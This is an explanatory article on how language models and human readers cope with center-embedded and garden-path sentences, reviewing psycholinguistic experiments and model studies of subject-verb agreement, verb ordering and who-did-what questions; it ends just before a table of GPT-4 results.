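# How language models handle nested clauses and garden-path sentences

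## Two kinds of difficult sentence and how people read them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict the next word of a text. For about ten years, researchers have often tested them on two kinds of grammatical sentence that people find hard. In a center-embedded sentence, one clause sits inside another and separates the outer clause's subject from its verb. The opening of a garden-path sentence suggests a reading that later words rule out. Psychologists have used the same two kinds since the 1960s and 1970s to study how people work out a sentence's structure as they read it.

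"The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" is center-embedded. Most readers can follow it as far as "saw" but get confused at "chased", where a second verb directly follows the first and it is hard to tell who is chasing whom. "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is a garden-path sentence. Readers think the man is hunting the deer until they reach "ran", which needs a subject. Only "the deer" can be that subject, so the sentence doesn't say what the man was hunting.

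### Nested clauses

A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a subject and its verb. A nested dependency begins and ends inside another. In the cat sentence, "boy … saw" lies inside "dog … chased", which lies inside "cat … meowed". A reader has to remember each subject until reaching its verb.

| Words just read | Subjects without a verb | What the reader now knows |
|---|---|---|
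| The cat | cat | |
| that the dog | cat, dog | |
| that the boy | cat, dog, boy | |
| saw | cat, dog | The boy saw the dog |
| chased | cat | The dog chased the cat |
| meowed | none | The cat meowed |

Each noun joins the end of the list and each verb removes the most recent noun, so the verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects. Two of the nouns also have two roles. The dog is the agent of the chasing (the one doing it) and also the thing the boy saw.

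"The boy saw the dog that chased the cat that meowed" reports the same three events. Linguists call this sentence right-branching because each new clause attaches to the end of the one before. The reader never has more than one subject waiting for its verb, and hardly anyone has trouble with the sentence.

Depth is the number of clauses embedded one inside another within the main clause. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has depth 1, and the sentence in the table has depth 2. Each additional level of depth adds one noun and one verb. *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (Hardt, 2025) counts the same way but uses the term "levels". A "doubly" center-embedded sentence has depth 2. Counting the main clause as well, or counting the nouns before the first verb, gives a number one higher, which is easy to miss when comparing papers.

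Nesting also puts other nouns between a subject and its verb. An attractor is a noun near the verb, other than its subject, that may cause the verb to take the wrong number (singular or plural). The encyclopedia article *Sentence Processing* (Wagers and Dillon, 2025) gives the example of a contract "between the two parties" that "were" found invalid. Readers often miss the error because "parties" is plural and close to the verb.

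The classic explanation of why nested clauses are hard to understand comes from *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963), by the psychologist George Miller and the linguist Noam Chomsky. They distinguished knowing a language from using it in real time, much as knowing the rules of multiplication differs from multiplying long numbers in one's head. English grammar sets no limit on how deeply clauses can nest, but a reader has a finite memory and takes in the words in one pass.

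Their argument rests on a construction. Take a grammar whose rules each rewrite one symbol as a string of others, regardless of context, and fix an amount of memory. From these one can build, mechanically, a device that can recover the structure of sentences up to some degree of self-embedding, meaning a phrase inside another of the same type with material on both sides. Beyond that degree the device fails. More memory raises the limit, and the rules stay as they were. For sentences like the one about the cat, this degree is the same number as depth. (The "depth" that the linguist Victor Yngve proposed in 1960 is a different quantity. It counts the grammatical symbols a speaker has postponed, so branching to the left adds to it.)

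Miller and Chomsky concluded that long sentences should cause no special trouble as long as they branch to one side. For example, "John's book's cover" is easy to read, while the nested version, "The cover that the book that John has has", is painful. Their argument implies that a finite reader must fail at some depth of nesting, but only experiments can determine that depth.

People begin to struggle with nested clauses at depth 2. Hardt cites a 1995 study in which Thomas asked people to rate sentences on a quick first reading. Sentences at depth 1 were easy, but one more clause made them nearly incomprehensible. Hardt also reviews a 1986 study of German and Dutch that found a similar jump in difficulty after depth 1, with somewhat different constructions. Readers may even accept a depth-2 sentence that is missing one of its three verbs.

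Edward Gibson made the memory explanation more exact in 1998 with his Syntactic Prediction Locality Theory. As Hardt summarizes it, every partial sentence a reader holds in mind adds to the load on memory, and at "boy" in the cat sentence there are three. A word also gets harder to hold in memory as more material follows it. No words separate "boy" from "saw", but four separate "dog" from "chased" and eight separate "cat" from "meowed". In the right-branching version, the gap is never more than one word.

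Grodner and Gibson (2005) tested the claim about distance in two self-paced reading studies, in which people press a key to see each word and a computer records the time. The sentences were unambiguous, so misreading could not explain a delay. The more words there were between a new word and the earlier one it belonged to, the harder it was for readers to connect them.

Sentences of depth 2 are also very rare, which complicates the explanation. *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses* (Karlsson, 2007) analyzed 119 real examples of clauses nested to depth 2 or more, from seven European languages including English, Finnish and Latin. The deepest written examples reached depth 3, and in speech even depth 2 was practically absent. The pattern of the cat sentence, in which each outer noun is the object of the next clause inward, did not occur. Clauses added at the end of a sentence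 can nest more deeply. *Multiple final embedding of clauses* (Karlsson, 2010) found that each extra level, down to four or five, is about seven times rarer than the last.

Researchers disagree about whether the difficulty of these sentences causes their rarity or results from it. Miller and Chomsky held that people avoid them because they are as hard to say as to understand. Karlsson took the limits on nesting as evidence that unbounded nesting is not a central feature of language in use. His counts also went against the 1963 chapter's claim that nesting clauses of the same type is harder than nesting clauses of different types. People may also find nesting at depth 2 hard partly because they get little practice at it. Grodner and Gibson argued that experience alone does not easily account for their reading times. That seems right, but their result doesn't rule out a contribution from practice.

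The rarity of deeply nested clauses also matters for language models, since they learn from text. A model that handles nesting of depth 3 was probably trained on few natural examples, though its training data may have included linguistics textbooks' example sentences about rats, cats and dogs many times.

### Garden paths

Many English sentence structures lead people to a wrong first reading, and tests of language models mostly use four of them. The examples below come from *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025). The disambiguating word is the word that rules out the first reading.

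| Type | Example | First reading | Disambiguating word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject/object (NP/Z) | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | The man hunted the deer | ran |
| NP/S | The policeman saw the lights were off. | The policeman saw the lights | were |
| Noun/verb | The complex houses married soldiers. | Some houses are complex | married |
| Reduced relative | The chef hired last month worked overtime. | The chef hired someone | worked |

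NP stands for noun phrase, a noun together with the words that belong to it. In the NP/Z type, the reader takes a noun phrase as the object of "hunted", which has no object (Z stands for zero). In the NP/S type, "saw" turns out to be followed by a whole sentence, "the lights were off". The noun/verb type depends on a word like "houses" that can be either. The table's example of this type is slightly loose, because the grammar also allows the reading that complicated houses married soldiers, which only common sense rules out. A reduced relative is a relative clause with words left out, as in "the chef hired last month", which is short for "the chef who was hired last month". It misleads because the past tense "hired" and the participle "hired" look the same.

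Reanalysis means giving up a first reading and building another. *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001) sets out the steps for the deer sentence. The reader first attaches "the deer" to "hunted". Some theories explain this by a general preference for adding new words to the current clause, others by the missing comma and the fact that "hunt" usually has an object. At "ran", the reader finds a verb without a subject and makes the deer its agent. This repairs the second clause, but the reader still has to remove the deer as the object of "hunted" and reread "hunted" as a verb without an object.

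The longer readers have held a wrong reading, the harder it is to recover from it. Ferreira and Henderson (1991) found that adjectives before the noun, as in "the brown and furry deer", have little effect on recovery, while a relative clause after the noun, as in "the deer that was brown and furry", makes recovery much harder. The added length is similar, but "deer" comes earlier in the second version, so readers have taken it for the prey for longer by the time they reach "ran".

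Christianson and colleagues tested whether readers fully reanalyze garden-path sentences. They showed students sentences like the one about the deer and then asked, "Did the man hunt the deer?" A reader who has fully reanalyzed the sentence should answer no. In the first experiment, the words appeared one at a time, and 47.6% of answers were a wrong "yes" for the version in which the deer ran into the woods. When another 36 students read whole sentences at their own pace, the figure was 36.1%. The students were also confident, averaging 3.41 out of 4 across all their answers.

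Part of the effect is ordinary inference. If a man is hunting and a deer is nearby, students can reasonably guess that he is hunting the deer. The team tested for this with control sentences that had no garden path. "While the man hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods" still drew 26.2% wrong answers in the first experiment and 13.5% in the second. Inference explained a larger share in a later experiment, which simply reversed the order of the two clauses: 62.1% of answers were wrong with the garden path and 49.2% without it.

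The best evidence comes from verbs such as "dress" and "bathe". Without an object, "Anna dressed" means that Anna dressed herself, so readers have no reason to guess that she dressed someone else. The team compared sentences such as "While Anna dressed the baby that was small and cute spit up ..." with two kinds of control, one with the clauses reversed and one with a comma after "dressed". These are the percentages of wrong "yes" answers.

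| Verb | Garden path | Clauses reversed | Garden path | With comma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dress, bathe and similar | 65.6 | 12.5 | 57.3 | 11.5 |
| Hunt, write and similar | 75.0 | 49.0 | 71.9 | 41.7 |

Each pair of columns comes from only 16 students, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. But a single comma removed most of the errors with "dress", and general reasoning about babies seems unlikely to explain that.

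The students had at least partly reanalyzed the sentence, since about 90% of their answers to questions about the main clause ("Did the deer run into the woods?") were right. Many of them must have believed both that the deer ran away and that the man was hunting it. Christianson and colleagues called this "good enough" reading, in which people repair a sentence only until it makes sense to them, even if part of the first reading remains.

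In *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) used eye tracking to study why misreadings persist. They asked whether readers never build the right structure or build it without clearing away the wrong one, and favored the second explanation.

The choice of question matters when testing comprehension, in people or in models. These students would have looked like excellent readers if they had been asked only about the main clause, because only the question about the first clause exposed their error.

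How people see the sentence also affects their accuracy. Amouyal and colleagues report human accuracy of 13.3% on subject/object sentences, 18.5% on noun/verb sentences, 29.7% on NP/S sentences, 41.7% on reduced relatives and 32.3% on center-embedded sentences of depth 2. The subject/object figures come from an earlier study by the group. For the other types, each participant read one test sentence, word by word at half a second a word, and had five seconds to answer, with late answers counted as wrong. The students in 2001 who read at their own pace got 71.4% right on the short, plausible subject/object sentences. There is therefore no single human accuracy for a sentence type against which to judge a model.

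Some of the answer keys are also debatable. The expected answer to "Did the policeman see the lights?" is no, but a policeman who sees that the lights are off may well have seen the lights.

### Predicting the next word

At each point in a text, a language model computes a probability for every word that might come next. (Most models work with pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the words that actually follow become more probable. Miller and Chomsky discussed early models that look up the last few words in a table of frequencies, and thought them hopeless as an account of how people use language. One of their examples has fourteen words between the subject "people" and its verb "are". A table that reached back far enough to include "people" would need an entry for every possible string of fifteen words, which comes to 10⁴⁵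 entries with a vocabulary of just 1,000 words.

Neural networks do not use the table. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and after each word updates a fixed-length list of numbers, which is all it retains of the text so far. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network that learns what to keep in this list and what to drop. It was the standard choice in the first studies of nested sentences.

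Nearly all of today's large language models use the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It keeps a separate list of numbers for every word and uses an operation called attention to calculate how much each earlier word should contribute to the current prediction.

An LSTM has to fit "cat", "dog" and "boy" into one store of fixed size, rather like the finite device of 1963. A transformer still has the numbers for "cat" available when it reaches "meowed", as long as the text doesn't exceed the maximum length it can handle. But it still has to work out which noun belongs to which verb.

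Surprisal turns a model's predictions into a measure of difficulty. It is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, and with base 2 the unit is the bit:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Suppose a model gives "ran" a probability of 1 in 1,024 after "While the man hunted the deer", which is a surprisal of 10 bits. With a comma after "hunted", the probability might be 1 in 16, or 4 bits, so the garden path adds 6 bits of surprisal. These numbers are invented, but the comparison is standard.

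Wagers and Dillon describe a long-running debate about whether human difficulty at such a word comes from its low probability or from recognizing and repairing a mistake. Surprisal, which measures only how improbable a word is, matches the first view. It has no separate term for repair, and it cannot show whether a reader still believes that the man hunted the deer.

Researchers question a model in words, as they would a person. They often use a few-shot prompt, which shows the model some solved examples before the test item. Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write intermediate text before answering. This lets them go back over the sentence as often as they need to, which people could not do in experiments that showed them each word for half a second.

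## Choosing the right verb across nested clauses

Researchers have a simple way to test whether a model connects an English verb with its subject. They give the model an opening such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The model passes if the correct form is more probable, so guessing would score 50%. The test comes from psychology, where Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller showed in 1991 that people who continue such openings make more errors when the noun in between differs in number from the subject, as "cabinet" differs from "keys".

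Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg applied the test to language models in 2016, using an LSTM. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), which reviews this line of work, the network usually chose the right verb form but became less accurate as more nouns came between the subject and the verb.

Crude rules can score well, so a high score doesn't prove that a model has worked out the structure of the sentence. *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?* (Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé, 2021) showed this with a French construction. In the French for "the offers that the directors have accepted", the word for "accepted" takes a plural ending because "offers" is plural. The team collected 68,497 such sentences from books and tried four rules that ignore grammar: agree with the first noun, with the last noun, with the last word that shows number, or with whichever number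 is more common so far. The last-noun rule was right 88.6% of the time, more often than the team's LSTMs (80.8%) and nearly as often as their transformers (93.5%).

The two kinds of network differed much more on the 3,149 sentences where all four rules give the wrong answer. Transformers got 74.1% of these right, but LSTMs got only 34.9%. When the team shuffled the words before the verb, the transformers fell to 32.6% on the same sentences, so they had been using word order. Nested clauses are useful for this kind of test because researchers can easily choose nouns that make every simple rule fail.

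### A prediction from inside an LSTM

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) used nested clauses to test a prediction based on the inner workings of a network. In 2019, Yair Lakretz and several of the same coauthors had studied an English LSTM with 1,300 units, which are numbers that the network updates after each word. They set one unit at a time to zero, which researchers call ablation, and repeated the agreement test on sentences like "The boy near the car smiles".

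Switching off one unit pushed accuracy toward chance when the subject was singular, and switching off another did the same for plural subjects. No other unit had a comparable effect. Both units took on a value at the subject and held it until the verb, even when a noun of the other number came in between. Other units also encoded number, but they switched to the number of each new noun, so they could help only when no noun of the other number intervened. *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (Lakretz, Dehaene and King, 2020) calls the two that held their value long-range number units and the others short-range number units.

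The team predicted that such a network would have trouble with two long dependencies at once. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the long-range units have to hold the grammatical number of "boy" until "knows". That leaves only the short-range units to store the number of "farmer", and they lose it at "fathers". The network should therefore get "knows" right and "watches" wrong. If the inner clause is just "that the farmer watches", the short-range units may be enough.

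The team tested this in Italian, partly because the available Italian LSTM handled nested sentences better than the English one. The Italian network had 1,300 units and was trained on 80 million words of Wikipedia. To check that the mechanism was not an accident of one network, the researchers first trained 19 more copies from different random starting values and switched off units in order of importance. On sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor, average accuracy dropped to chance after two units were switched off. It fell to about 10% as more were removed, because the networks then predicted the singular verb almost every time.

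The main experiment used four structures. In the "successive" structures, the first subject's verb comes before the second subject, so only one subject-verb dependency is open at a time.

| Structure | Example, in English | Prediction for the inner verb |
|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy loves … | Good |
| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows … | Good |
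| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids … | None |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids … | Poor |

Every noun could be singular or plural, and the network was given 4,096 sentences of each structure. It made almost no errors on the successive structures. In the nested structures, its accuracy on the outer verb was above chance. The inner verb was harder when the two subjects differed in number. In the short version, the network made many errors on this verb but stayed above chance, and in the long version it fell below chance.

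If the network had simply lost the inner subject's number, it would have been right about half the time. It scored below 50% because it usually made the inner verb agree with the outer subject, whose number the long-range units were storing.

The team then tried the same sentences on 61 psychology students in Milan, all native Italian speakers. The words appeared one at a time, two per second, and the students had to spot errors. Each student saw 540 sentences over two sessions. A third were acceptable, a third had a verb of the wrong number, and the rest were fillers, some with other errors. The researchers counted how often the students missed a wrong verb.

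The students' errors resembled the network's in several ways. They found successive sentences fairly easy. In nested sentences, they missed more wrong verbs when the two subjects differed in number, especially when the wrong verb was the inner one. But the long inner clause did not hurt them significantly more than the short one, and they stayed slightly above chance on the long clause's verb (p = 0.028).

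It is surprising that the inner verb was harder, since the outer verb is always farther from its subject and Gibson's memory theory says that distance makes words harder to connect. But his theory is about reading effort rather than missed agreement errors, so the two results don't directly conflict. One possible explanation comes from the LSTM, which keeps the first subject in a protected store and has to process later subjects without it.

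*What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* extends this reasoning to depth 2. The long-range units should track the outermost dependency and the short-range units the innermost, leaving neither to track the middle one. This fits the finding that readers accept depth-2 sentences with the middle verb missing, such as "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack".

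Lakretz and his coauthors did not think the network failed because it had seen too little text. It had seen 80 million words, while they estimated that a child hears fewer than 30 million in the first three years. Long nested clauses are also rare in human experience. They concluded that the network had no general procedure for nesting, only a good solution for the sentences it saw most often. They left open whether people have such a procedure or can merely keep track of two long dependencies at once, while the network can track only one.

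### Transformers and three extra words

A transformer might be expected to avoid this limit because it doesn't have to compress the whole sentence into a store of fixed size. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested eight transformers: four sizes of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model), two sizes of RoBERTa, and two small Italian models. RoBERTa fills in missing words using the text on both sides, while the others process text from left to right, as people do. The baseline was an English LSTM.

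The English sentences came in a short version, "The keys that the man holds are", and a long version, "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". In the short version, the GPT-2 models made almost no errors on "holds". The three smaller models had error rates of up to 20% on the outer verb, "are", while the largest, GPT-2 XL, was nearly perfect on both verbs.

Adding three words, such as "behind the daughters", changed this. The researchers label each condition by whether the outer subject, the inner subject and the attractor are singular (S) or plural (P), in that order. In PSP, a sentence might begin "The actors that the boy behind the daughters", and the next word should be "interrupts". All four GPT-2 models fell below chance on this inner verb in PSP, and the LSTM and the two RoBERTa models did so in both PSP and SPS. The English models stayed above chance on the outer verb.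 The Italian transformers did poorly even on the short sentences, so the team thought they had had too little training and drew few conclusions from them.

These sentences have depth 1. People can read "The actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts are famous" without much trouble, and the transformers did well on the short version, which has the same depth. The extra phrase, "behind the daughters", separates the inner subject from its verb and puts another noun right before the verb. Depth alone therefore doesn't explain the failure; distance and attractors matter too. The extra phrase alone doesn't explain it either, because the LSTM in the Italian experiment coped with the same kind of phrase when the two dependencies came one after the other.

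The condition labels also show why PSP and SPS are so hard. In PSP, the first noun, the last noun and most of the nouns are plural, but the correct verb is singular. SPS is the reverse. All four French rules would fail on both. A model that relied only on such rules should do equally badly on both, but GPT-2 fell below chance on only one.

GPT-2 also favored plural verbs, consistently making more errors when the correct verb was singular. Lakretz and his coauthors suggested that this bias depends on which form is marked with an extra ending, which in English is the singular verb, with its "-s". In Italian the plural is the marked form, and the Italian LSTM had favored singular verbs.

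Frequency is another possible cause, and *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) shows how it acts early in training. The study tested small transformers from the Pythia family at successive stages of training, on sentences like "The athletes near the bike know". The models had 14 million to 410 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), with ten versions of each size. At first they gave the higher probability to the more common verb form, regardless of the subject. For "be" this was "is", and for other verbs it was the plural, since "admire" is more frequent than "admires". Next they began to match the verb to the noun just before it. When the rarer form was correct, accuracy rose sharply if that noun was the subject or an attractor of the same number. When the common form was correct, accuracy dropped if that noun was an attractor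 of the other number. Accuracy improved in all conditions together only after that.

A leftover preference for common forms would explain why GPT-2 failed in PSP but not in SPS. It wouldn't explain why RoBERTa failed in both. Michaelov and Arnett used no nested clauses, so applying their finding to these sentences is a guess. Their results also show that averages can be misleading, since the average scores rose slowly and smoothly while scores in individual conditions jumped up and down.

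### Giving models and people the same preparation

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that this comparison, which seemed to favor people, was unfair. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024), he pointed out that the Milan students had done 40 practice trials at the start of each session and been told after every sentence whether they were right. They also knew they were in an experiment and that the experimenter wanted correct answers. The models had received only the opening of a sentence.

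Language models learn from all kinds of text, including hurried forum posts and jokes in deliberately bad grammar, and without context a model's most probable next word reflects all of it. Lampinen compared testing a model without context to shouting a question at a stranger in the street. He also noted that both people and models tend to reuse sentence structures they have recently seen, so the students' hundreds of trials may have helped them even without the feedback.

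He tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model from 2022, and a smaller version with 7 billion parameters. He used the English test items from 2022, with 512 sentences in each condition. Before each item, he put either two or eight correct sentences, without instructions. The two-sentence prompts contained only short nested clauses, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy". The eight-sentence prompts also included one or two long ones from the easier conditions. No example came from the hardest conditions, and the nouns and verbs differed from those in the test. As before, he scored the models by comparing two probabilities.

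The table gives the percentage of errors on the inner verb. The last column shows how often the students missed a wrong inner verb the first time they encountered one in that condition after their practice trials.

| Condition | 70B, no examples | 70B, two examples | 70B, eight examples | 7B, eight examples | People, first encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | 25.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 14.5 |
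| SSP | 72.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 32.7 |
| SPS | 14.9 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27.3 |
| SPP | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 40.0 |
| PSS | 40.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 9.7 | 61.8 |
| PSP | 91.8 | 19.2 | 15.8 | 21.6 | 53.7 |
| PPS | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 20.0 |
| PPP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.9 |

Without examples, the large model did as badly as GPT-2 had. With two, its errors in PSP fell from 91.8% to 19.2%. Lampinen reports that with either prompt both models also beat the students' average over the whole experiment in the hard conditions. (His text puts every eight-example error rate for the 70B model below 10%, which doesn't match the 15.8% in his table.)

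The first column also shows that, without examples, the noun next to the verb misled the model more than the outer subject did. In SSP, both subjects are singular, so the outer subject cannot explain the errors. Yet 72.0% of the model's choices were wrong, compared with 25.3% when the attractor was singular too. Making the attractor plural adds about 50 points to the error rate whether the outer subject is singular or plural, while making the outer subject plural adds only 15 to 20. The LSTM failed differently, by making the inner verb agree with the outer subject.

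The examples might teach the model how nested clauses work, or they might only signal that careful grammar is coming. To test this, Lampinen replaced the nested examples one by one with sentences that had no nesting, like "The singers know that the violinist plays". Errors in PSP rose somewhat but stayed well below the students' rate even with no nested example left. This suggests that the examples mainly signal that careful grammar is coming, and that having just seen the structure helps a little more.

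The choice of examples still mattered. A two-sentence prompt with only one nested sentence brought PSP errors to about the human level. Prompts he put together at random, without balancing singular and plural, sometimes worked noticeably worse than the ones he chose himself. Telling the model that it was taking part in a language study and should use correct grammar hardly helped. Introducing the sentence as one of Noam Chomsky's examples of difficult grammatical sentences helped a lot, though accuracy on PSP sentences stayed below chance.

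Without examples, the 70B model chose the wrong outer verb about three times in four when the outer subject was singular and the inner one plural. Eight examples cut this error rate to about 9%. But in PSP, they raised the model's error rate on the outer verb from 3.7% to 21.3%, while the 7B model's error rate with the same examples was under 1%.

#### Deeper nesting and more attractors

Lampinen then kept the eight examples and made the sentences harder in two ways. First, he inserted two more plural phrases before the verb, such as "by the bushes in the woods". Errors in PSP rose from 15.8% to 19.5%. Second, he raised the depth to 2 by putting a new plural subject in front, as in "The people whom the actors that the boy behind the daughters …". Errors on the innermost verb rose to 38.7% in PSP but stayed below 10% in every other condition.

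He took this as evidence that the model was not relying mainly on closeness to the verb, since nouns right before the verb did less harm than a noun at the far end of the sentence. That seems fair for the prompted model, though the same model without examples had been very sensitive to the nearest noun. Attractors also affect measurements of models' internal states. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a tool for reading sentence structure from those states links subjects to verbs less accurately when sentences have more prepositional phrases.

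The model's error rate of 38.7% was still lower than the students' error rate on their first PSP sentences at depth 1. Nobody tested people on the deeper sentences, but they would probably do badly, given how quickly human comprehension breaks down at depth 2.

The model is very unlikely to have memorized the answers. A search of its web training text found none of the test sentences. A looser search for any words in roughly the long nested pattern found 181 matches. All 50 of the matches Lampinen read had a singular first noun, most began with "The fact that", and at least 7 contained clear grammatical errors. The search found no matches for the deeper pattern, although it could have missed sentences with slightly different wording.

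*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) tests whether models need even these few examples by removing sentences with other nouns between subject and verb, and sentences with center embedding, from a model's training text. Both kinds of sentence are evidence that verbs agree with their grammatical subject and not with the nearest noun. Comparing models trained with and without them can show how much a model's grasp of agreement depends on having seen them.

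#### A second look at the students

Lampinen also reanalyzed the data from Milan, which Lakretz shared with him. The original result, that people stay above chance on the inner verb of long nested clauses, was an average over two sessions with constant feedback. On their first encounter after practice, the students did no better than chance, missing 53.7% of wrong inner verbs in PSP and 61.8% in PSS. They seemed to improve with repetition, but the trend was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.063). Only 55 students finished the experiment, and each saw a wrong inner verb in PSP just five times.

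Chance performance is harder to define for the students than for the models. A model must choose between two verb forms, so guessing gives an error rate of 50%. The students had to notice an error, and the analysis counts only the sentences that contained one. A student who called every sentence correct would miss all the errors, and one who was quick to suspect errors would miss few, regardless of how well either understood the sentences. A student error rate near 50% could therefore reflect guessing or a habit of letting odd sentences pass.

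The students also read Italian while the models read English, and the two languages mark number on verbs differently. The students could wait until the end of the sentence before giving their final answer, while the models had to choose immediately. Chinchilla was trained on far more text than any person will ever read. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* attributes the success of large models on these sentences to their perfect access to a lot of context at once, which human memory does not allow.

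The 2022 result therefore no longer supports the claim that transformers cannot handle two long dependencies at once. Chinchilla usually could after a couple of ordinary sentences. The stronger claim, that models are better at this than people, is based on a comparison across two languages and two tasks. It is plausible for the hard conditions, where the gap is wide. To establish it, someone would have to give English speakers the same openings, few examples and choice of two verbs that the model received.

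### Putting two verbs in order

Agreement has another weakness as a test of nesting. There are only two answers, so a model can be right without knowing which noun does what. A test from a 2019 study by Ethan Wilcox and colleagues asks instead whether a model expects the verbs in the right order. Take these two sentences:

- The flower that the girl picked wilted.
- The flower that the girl wilted picked.

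"The flower that the girl picked wilted" makes sense, but swapping the verbs doesn't, because girls pick flowers and flowers wilt. "Wilt" also doesn't normally take an object, which rules out the girl wilting the flower. *Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models* (Pérez-Mayos, Táboas García and colleagues, 2021) explains that the test uses plausibility and the need for an object to check whether the model has kept track of both nouns and predicts their verbs in reverse order. The model passes an item if the verbs have lower surprisal in the correct order than in the swapped one. A second version puts extra words before the verbs.

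In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) included both versions in a set of 34 grammar tests, now available on the SyntaxGym website. They tested several kinds of network, which they trained on 1 million to 42 million words of news, and five existing models. Across the 34 tests, the type of network affected scores more than the amount of training text did. Networks also trained on sentence diagrams did as well as networks trained on text alone with about a hundred times the data.

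GPT-2 XL scored close to the maximum on a group of five SyntaxGym tests that included center embedding, and extra words before the verbs made no difference. The same model fell below chance in PSP, although both results concern sentences of depth 1, some with added phrases. One possible explanation is that the average over five tests hides a weaker score on one of them. The meaning of the nouns also helps identify the right verb in SyntaxGym's sentences, but not in the agreement sentences, where all the nouns are people, any of whom could interrupt or avoid any other. In PSP, the two plural nouns also favor the wrong answer.

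Pérez-Mayos and colleagues translated the center-embedding tests into Spanish and ran them on several BERT- and RoBERTa-type models, which they made to predict words from left to right. How well a multilingual model handled center embedding depended on the language, so a good score in English may not carry over to other languages.

Real text often contains the same kind of clues as SyntaxGym's sentences. Lampinen found sentences beginning "The fact that" in Chinchilla's training data. A model can often match the verbs in these sentences to their subjects by meaning alone, since a fact cannot listen to or welcome anyone.

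## Asking who did what in center-embedded sentences

A model can choose the right verb by meaning alone, so researchers also ask models directly who did what to whom. The cleanest tests use sentences in which any noun could go with any verb.

Hardt made center-embedded sentences by filling a template with words chosen at random from seven nouns, such as "teacher" and "driver", and five verbs, such as "saw" and "hit". One sentence of depth 2, without the optional "that", is "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy". The question is "Who saw who?", and the right answer is "the driver saw the student". In November and December 2024, Hardt asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 200 questions at each depth. Some prompts included solved examples, always of the same depth as the test sentence.

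### GPT-4 at depths 1 to 4

The table gives the percentage of right answers about the innermost verb.

| Model | Examples | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 | 38.5 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 | 84.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 54.5 | 35.5 | 11.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 100 | 88.5 | 58.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 84.5 | 64.0 | 53.5 | 45.5 |
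| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 76.0 | 46.5 | 21.0 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With five examples, GPT-4 still scored 84.5% at depth 4, but without them it scored 19.5%. Llama 3 70B did better than GPT-4 at depths 2 to 4 when neither had examples, but examples lowered Llama's scores.

Hardt counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected wording exactly, so the weakest scores are hard to interpret. A depth-1 sentence has two nouns, and a model that ordered them at random would be right half the time. Llama 3 8B was right once in 200 tries. It may have consistently reversed the nouns, but more likely it added words or otherwise broke the format. Format could also explain part of GPT-3.5's jump from 54.5% to 100% at depth 1, since the examples gave it a format to copy.

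Hardt read ten of GPT-4's errors in each of several settings, and when the prompt had no examples, every one named a wrong noun. Hardt's table of these errors also lists ten for a setting in which GPT-4 made none, so something in it is wrong. In 28 of the 30 errors about the innermost verb, GPT-4 named the right agent but the wrong object.

The agent is the noun right next to the verb. If GPT-4 always named that noun as the agent and picked the object at random from the others, it would score 100% at depth 1, 50% at depth 2, 33% at depth 3 and 25% at depth 4, which is close to its actual scores. So when given no examples, GPT-4 may have done little more than identify the noun next to the verb. Its perfect score at depth 1 is weak evidence that it did more, because only one other noun could be the object.

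#### Searching to the left

A model could also get the good scores with a simple trick. It could search left from "saw" and take the first noun phrase as the agent and the second as the object. This gives the right answer at every depth, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

Hardt's second test makes the trick harder to use by asking about the next verb out. In the example, "Who hit who?" has the answer "the student hit the teacher", so a model has to skip "saw" and "the driver" before it starts searching. It could still do this by counting words, because every noun phrase in the template has two words and every verb in the middle has one. Hardt's third test therefore lengthens some noun phrases, as in "the happy teacher" and "the short boy". These are GPT-4's percentages on the two tests.

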